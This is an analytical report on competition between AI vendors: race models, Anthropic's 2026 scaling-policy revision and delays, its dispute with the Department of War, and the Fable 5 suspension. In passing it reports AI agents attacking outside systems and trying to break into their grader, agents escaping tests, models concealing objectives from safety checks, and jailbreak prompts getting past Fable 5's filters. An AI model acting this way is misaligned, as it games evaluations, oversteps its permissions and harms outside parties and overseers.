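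Disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's progress. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each firm knows | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
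| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When two firms know nothing about their own or each other's capability, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.01, which adds at most 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the firm would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The firm has nothing to gain, so it keeps its precautions. Once a leader knows that a rival is close behind, it has a clear reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally adds to the danger, but they noted an exception, which the table also shows. When enmity is low, firms that know everyone's capability can be safer than firms that know only their own, because a leader that knows it is comfortably ahead doesn't need to take risks.

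AI vendors know a good deal about each other's progress because they publish test results with nearly every release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also estimated that frontier companies in the US are rarely more than a few months apart. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a vendor to keep an expensive promise just because it made one.

### How repeat customers change the race

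The theoretical model assumes a single race with one prize, whereas AI vendors sell a new version every few months. Anthropic didn't lose all its customers when OpenAI released Astra, and many businesses pay both companies. A vendor that comes second can keep selling and try again, which reduces the reward for cutting corners on safety in any one round.

Selling repeatedly also gives customers time to find out which vendors are careless. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful developers pay for precautions, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback that becomes more likely the more often they skip precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a careless developer may also be found out, after which nobody adopts its product.

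Suppose two vendors share sales of $100 million per round in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost $5 million. If both are careful, each makes $45 million. A vendor that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast and takes 60% of the sales, unless customers find out, in which case it gets nothing. If p is the chance of being found out, cutting corners pays only if:

60 × (1 − p) > 45, or p < 25%

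These figures are invented, but in practice p must vary a lot between safeguards. Customers notice quickly if a model deletes their files, but they may never learn that a vendor loosened a biology filter or trained a model it could not yet protect from theft. So the need for repeat business gives vendors a much stronger reason to keep promises about reliability than to keep promises to hold models back.

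The original model is also too optimistic about companies because it assumes that a firm loses everything in a disaster, which gives even a reckless team some reason to be careful. When the harm falls on outsiders and the vendor escapes liability, the vendor can rationally take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

People also seem to behave roughly as the theory suggests when they race each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and they responded to their opponent's last choice and their own position. Those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. A company's board has far more at stake than these participants and more time to think, but the result is a reason to be cautious about promises from a vendor that is ahead, because it hasn't yet faced the strongest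 temptation to break them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic retained its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards in the October 2024 version.

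Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separated what it planned to do regardless of what its rivals did from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
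| Aim | An acceptable level of risk from Anthropic's own models | Lower risk from the industry as a whole |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific lists of controls | Strong arguments that the risk is contained |

Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what rivals do. It said it would maintain or improve its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals. It said it would grade its own progress toward these goals, but described them as "not hard commitments".

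Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that one careful developer can't control the risk from everyone else. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

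Anthropic dropped the promise because of the prospect of competition, before any rival had tested it. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

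### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 lists the competitive situations in which Anthropic will delay. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

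If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic thought likely and the one where the race model predicts the most danger. The promise to wait only while in the lead closely resembles the model's result that a leader takes more precautions the bigger its lead. Anthropic has promised to do what a rational competitor would do anyway, which makes the promise easier to believe but less useful.

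The promise to match careful rivals is more valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, news of a rival's capability can lead a firm to cut its precautions. Under its appendix, Anthropic must take more precautions when it has evidence of a rival's. Vendors could therefore make each other safer by letting outsiders verify their safeguards, even if publishing test scores makes them less safe. But Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

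If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because others are imposing similar risks, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and safeguards. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, must also both approve the risk report. Mowshowitz, reading the company's share filing, concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, so the trust's approval is a weaker check on the founders.

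Frequent revision weakens the framework further, because a customer or employee who relies on a particular commitment can't assume it will last until the next model. Anthropic does promise to publish each revision by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so outsiders can at least see what has changed.

### Escape clauses at other vendors

Other vendors had made their promises depend on what rivals did before Anthropic rewrote its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of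 its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 framework already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 turned this exception into the general rule, which mattered but was a smaller change than some headlines suggested.

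OpenAI's clause has the clearest trigger, because outsiders can usually see when a rival has released a model. It also limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, since they must remain more protective than the careless rival's. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can easily meet this standard with only slightly stronger ones.

Studies of how well companies have kept their promises are only partly reassuring. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House starting in 2023. The companies earned a little over half the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it could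 still score zero.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. By March 2025, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. But a company gives up little by publishing a framework, and it chooses its own thresholds. Neither the agreement nor the frameworks show whether a vendor would keep a promise if doing so lost it a large share of its customers.

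### Why a company might refuse to stop alone

A vendor can have a reason other than profit for refusing to stop. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley gave the example of a company that thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. By the company's own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

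The same reasoning can apply to slowing down. Suppose also that the two companies are equally likely to finish first, and that slowing down would raise the company's own chance of a good outcome to 90% but cut its chance of finishing first to 20%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

Racing: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%

Slowing alone: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

If both companies slowed down equally and each gained ten points, the chance would be 80%. On these assumptions, a company that cared only about safety would want a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone, as Anthropic did in its framework.

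The calculation depends heavily on the belief that the rival is less careful. If the rival's AI also had an 80% chance of going well, the overall chance would be 80% with racing and 82% with slowing alone, so slowing alone would help, though it would hurt the company's business. Leaders of several companies may each believe that theirs is the careful one, and they can't all be right.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to control the pace of AI development. Prominent researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman signed it, but the signatories had an interest in this explanation because it puts less of the responsibility on their employers.

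In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, partly in an attempt to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

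The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Limiting the pace of development itself would require companies to agree, with government support for some of the agreement. This fit version 3.0 of the framework and the race model, because outside evaluators slow a company down much less than a delay does.

### What Anthropic told investors

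In its October share filing, Anthropic could have told future shareholders how much growth it would give up for safety. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept the embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

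According to Mowshowitz, the filing's core business plan is to "close the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build better ones). He says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month earlier, its chief executive had warned that the same process could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

These positions are partly compatible. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes routine code to AI that designs its successor without people understanding or intervening. He opposes the extreme version and calls it dangerous for any company. But a company that expects to lose unless it automates more of its research has a strong incentive to stop just short of that extreme and to set its limit where its rivals set theirs.

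Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its S-1, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a prospectus is a poor place to look for a promise of restraint. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a statement that rivals might overtake Anthropic doesn't commit it to racing them.

By Mowshowitz's account of the filing, a special class of shares will let the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely, so ordinary shareholders can't easily force them to release a model. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company then raised $81 billion in its share sale on 19 November. It therefore won't run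 out of money if it waits a few months. Commercial pressure would more likely come from customers, rivals and the founders' own wish to stay in front.

### The delays of late 2026

Five weeks after the filing became public, Anthropic did slow down without waiting for its rivals. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it follows its users' intentions and human values) and protect its weights from theft. He was prepared to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

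Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Pausing releases costs Anthropic sales soon, because customers could otherwise be paying for the models, while delaying pretraining mainly affects its position months later, when the next model would have been ready.

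In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it still withheld Mythos Preview in April and delayed its next model in November. Its framework didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and Amodei described the November steps as voluntary. These decisions suggest that competition doesn't always prevent restraint, even when a vendor hasn't promised it. A vendor can withdraw a promise before having to keep it, but restraint it never promised is easier to end because nobody can accuse the vendor of breaking its word.

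OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training earlier in the year, after their agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems that summer. CyberScoop reports similar escapes at Google and Meta. A pause after an incident is easier to explain to customers and investors than a precautionary one, and Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted the November delay. RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had also slowed OpenAI that autumn, by about as much as Anthropic's six-week delay. If so, OpenAI had less chance to use those weeks to get ahead. However, there is much less evidence about OpenAI's delays than about Anthropic's, and even less about Google's and Meta's.

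Amodei called the cost of the six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. The loss of revenue looks smaller. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the delay eventually cost it a tenth of that, the loss would be about 1% of what it had just raised from investors.

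Investors didn't seem alarmed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have expected a more careful company to be worth more, or they may have thought the delay was trivial. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were probably exaggerated.

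A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's other measures are harder to explain as a normal break in the schedule. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If it only wanted good publicity, it could have announced a delay without reassigning those people.

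### Two or three days

The important question for the public is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates this with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the six-week delay postpones these capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thought this was slightly too low.

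The six-week delay to pretraining is forecast to set Anthropic back by only two or three days because the company didn't stop its research. While it waits, its staff can keep looking for better methods to use when training begins. If the forecast is right, Anthropic will make up about 94% of the delay. The forecast models a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence, but only a very large error would turn two or three days into six weeks.

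A short delay in dangerous capabilities can still be worthwhile. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No one can steal the weights before the model exists, so better security by January would help protect them even if the model arrived almost on schedule. But the forecast suggests that the delay gives governments and other vendors hardly any extra time to prepare.

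Anthropic also announced a small experiment that the forecasters expected to matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland gives estimates for this wait and for the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
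|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume the wait is repeated as models improve, which is why a 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a single six-week delay. But Anthropic has called its wait an experiment and could end it after one model.

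Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was unimpressed. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the proposed speed to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if the wait for each generation delayed progress by a full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

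Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and thinks it can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No one can test in advance whether this promise would survive competition. It depends on Anthropic's leaders reaching a conclusion that would end their business, when they might also believe that their rivals would carry on.

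### Whether rivals follow

Anthropic's restraint would achieve more if other vendors copied it. Amodei says that to encourage this "race to the top," he asks job candidates who accept an offer because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

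This could well work for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework. It is less likely to work for a long delay, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains customers while Anthropic waits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that applicants may praise a practice to get hired, misleading other companies about how much talented people care about it.

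His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards more powerful AI. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In the race model, a leader that inspires its rivals to work faster shortens its own lead, and with it the time it has for precautions. Amodei also admits that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one, so Anthropic's need for influence doesn't settle how hard it should try to stay in front.

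### Withheld models still work for the vendor

A vendor can withhold a model from sale and still use it internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model usually loses the vendor revenue, but its staff can still use the model to write code and do research. The vendor then falls behind in sales, but not necessarily in AI development. This makes withholding easier to sustain under competition, but less effective as a way to slow development.

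Anthropic has sometimes limited internal use as well. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is a bigger sacrifice than it might seem, because it takes a tool away from the people building the next product. The 14-day wait has the same effect, but staff can still use a new model for other purposes, including safety research.

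Using models internally creates risks that customer filters cannot stop. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research. According to the filing's risk factors, as reported by Nolan, a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. The agents that broke into outside systems in the summer did so from internal tests, so a decision not to sell them would not have protected anyone.

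Internal use is especially hard for outsiders to monitor. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic reports on an internal model only if it decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. That includes any model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must publish something within 30 days of deciding that a model qualifies, but that decision may come well after employees have begun using the model.

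## What happens when a powerful customer demands fewer limits?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic refused, even though the department had threatened to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors. This is the best-documented test of whether a vendor will keep its terms when a customer can punish it for doing so.

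### The two forbidden uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, even allowing offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

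In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department wanted the contract to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two.

Anthropic objected to Claude's use in weapons because it thought the model was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. It objected to surveillance because, it argued, existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain millions of scattered records about people's movements and purchases. No team of analysts could read them all, but a model could turn them into a profile of every person. A contract that allows all lawful uses would allow this. The objection to weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, while the objection to surveillance would last until the law changed.

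Both limits were only written terms, and the argument was only about what Anthropic would permit. Anthropic could not see or block the department's prompts, so the department could have broken the terms without Anthropic finding out.

### Why the department refused any limit

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording. He argued mainly that the elected government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights. Anthropic replied that it wanted no part in operational decisions and had excluded only two broad areas of use.

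The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the offer had a serious flaw, because a crew under missile attack can't wait for a vendor's approval.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

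By May the government's case rested mostly on whether it could trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a better argument than the one about switching off Claude, since a vendor with two limits today could add a third once the military depends on its product. But a customer worried about that can change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department do so.

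### The designation and the contractors

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. That second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which contradicted the idea that Claude was too dangerous to use.

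Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal designation of 3 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. A shipbuilder, for example, would have had to remove Claude from a targeting system but could have kept using it for payroll. Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden both uses. Taken literally, it would also have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from reselling Claude, because all three sell to the military. That would have closed one of Anthropic's main sales channels.

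Contractors had to respond before any court settled which version applied. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised them to look for supply-chain clauses in their contracts and warned that customers might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered work. After the government won in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may well do that, because running separate AI systems for military and other work is expensive, and a mistake could lose it a contract.

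### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department of War within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many military and intelligence uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols |
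| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| How the vendor enforces its limits | By contract alone | With classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |

OpenAI says it has its own red lines and can check that nobody crosses them because it runs the safeguards itself. It kept its models off devices in the field because someone could use the models there in autonomous weapons.

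OpenAI gave the department the wording that Anthropic had refused, but it kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had. If OpenAI's classifiers work as described, the department hired a vendor that could interfere with its work after punishing Anthropic, which had no such ability. This makes it harder to believe that fear of interference was the main reason for the designation.

OpenAI's arrangement has two weaknesses. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the department can cite the contract and demand that OpenAI change the filter. Surveillance is also hard to recognise from single requests, as are the attacks that Anthropic's data retention rule was meant to catch. Amodei, whose company had just lost the customer to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The memo leaked, and he apologised for it.

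Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. He was bargaining at the time, but OpenAI's quick agreement suggests he had alternatives. Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI had until then been happy to leave this work to Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses, but it could not stop the military from trying them with another vendor's model.

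### What the refusal cost and what it gained

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described one definite loss. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched its Food and Drug Administration work to a rival's model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies ordered their staff to stop using Claude within days.

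It is less clear how much government work Anthropic lost permanently. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. By then, a court order had suspended much of the ban, which may explain the difference.

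Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made this forecast while seeking a court's protection, and the full ban never took lasting effect. Amodei had also said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. The appeals court quoted him in April when it called the harm unclear, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

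The same judges saw some evidence that Anthropic had profited from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the app store. But app downloads mostly measure consumer interest, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses.

Anthropic's sales to businesses kept growing that spring, according to both Ramp's payment records and the company's own revenue figures, so there was no general flight of customers. The growth had begun well before the dispute, so it doesn't show that the refusal attracted anyone. Ramp's index probably also misses the large defence contractors that had the most reason to leave.

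Mythos also revived the government's interest. On 17 April, ten days after the announcement, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on the model. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. A ban on a vendor is evidently hard to maintain when the customer badly wants its product.

### Two courts disagree

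Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Lin suspended the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The department reaffirmed the designation in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

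Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising the administration in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The evidence included an email that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, a day after the department formally called Anthropic a threat to national security. He wrote about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

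Lin's order protects a vendor's right to argue for its limits, but a customer can still leave over them. She stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. Anthropic won because the government had done far more than switch suppliers.

On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continuing to use Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

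The case depended largely on the meaning of a few verbs. The act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this wording requires bad intent. The majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control with skill, so what mattered was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

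Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. That could include OpenAI, since its classifiers can block requests. The department has accepted the classifiers so far, but if the department changed its mind, OpenAI would be in a weak position under this ruling.

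The two decisions left the department free to exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems, while Lin's ruling remained in force against Trump's broader order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in California.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three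 major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

### Why these limits held when others changed

Anthropic loosened its filters and its data retention rule within months of customer complaints, but it kept two other limits when the US government objected to them. The money at stake explains some of the difference. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The filters and the retention rule affected customers worth far more.

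But Hegseth had threatened much more than the loss of one contract before Anthropic gave its answer. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the threat was to about a tenth of a year's revenue at the first quarter's rate. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 25% chance of losing that much, on top of $100 million a year from the agreement itself. The expected cost of refusing was then:

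$100 million + 0.25 × $2 billion = $600 million

That is about 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate. The 25% is invented, but a vendor that sells itself on safety could plausibly expect to lose 3% of its sales by giving in. So the size of the threat doesn't prove that Anthropic acted on principle.

Publicity is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's refusal. The limits had been in its military contracts from the start, and Amodei defended them in private emails for weeks before the press reported the dispute. His offer to help the department move to another supplier would have ended the dispute quietly. Publicity may have mattered more at the end, because Anthropic could hardly have backed down after saying publicly that it "cannot in good conscience" agree.

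There is little direct evidence about staff opinion. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose, and employees who had joined for that purpose might have left. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI had signed its deal anyway, so staff sympathy is evidently not always enough to stop a company.

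The kind of limit probably mattered most. A filter hinders honest customers every day, whereas an ordinary business never notices a ban on autonomous weapons. A vendor can also make a filter more precise and still say that it stops the same harm, but a contract allowing all lawful uses would contradict a ban on two of them.

This explanation also fits what Anthropic gave up. It had already granted the military looser terms than other customers and offered to remove most of the remaining restrictions. A large customer therefore obtained exemptions, as people who expect commercial pressure to weaken safeguards would predict. Only the last two limits held, and perhaps not in every detail. Anthropic was still sending the department new contract wording in early March, and Michael's email suggests he thought he could accept it.

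## Can governments, auditors or courts hold the limits in place?

In March 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing to remove limits. In June it took the company's best model off the market because it thought the limits were too easy to get round. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the June order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order showed that an outside authority has considerable power over a vendor but can aim that power poorly.

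### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* quotes people who said agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved its launch.

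Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws its filters should have kept it from discussing, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials about the model.

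Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and did not explain the threat. But David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Sacks's account appears in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

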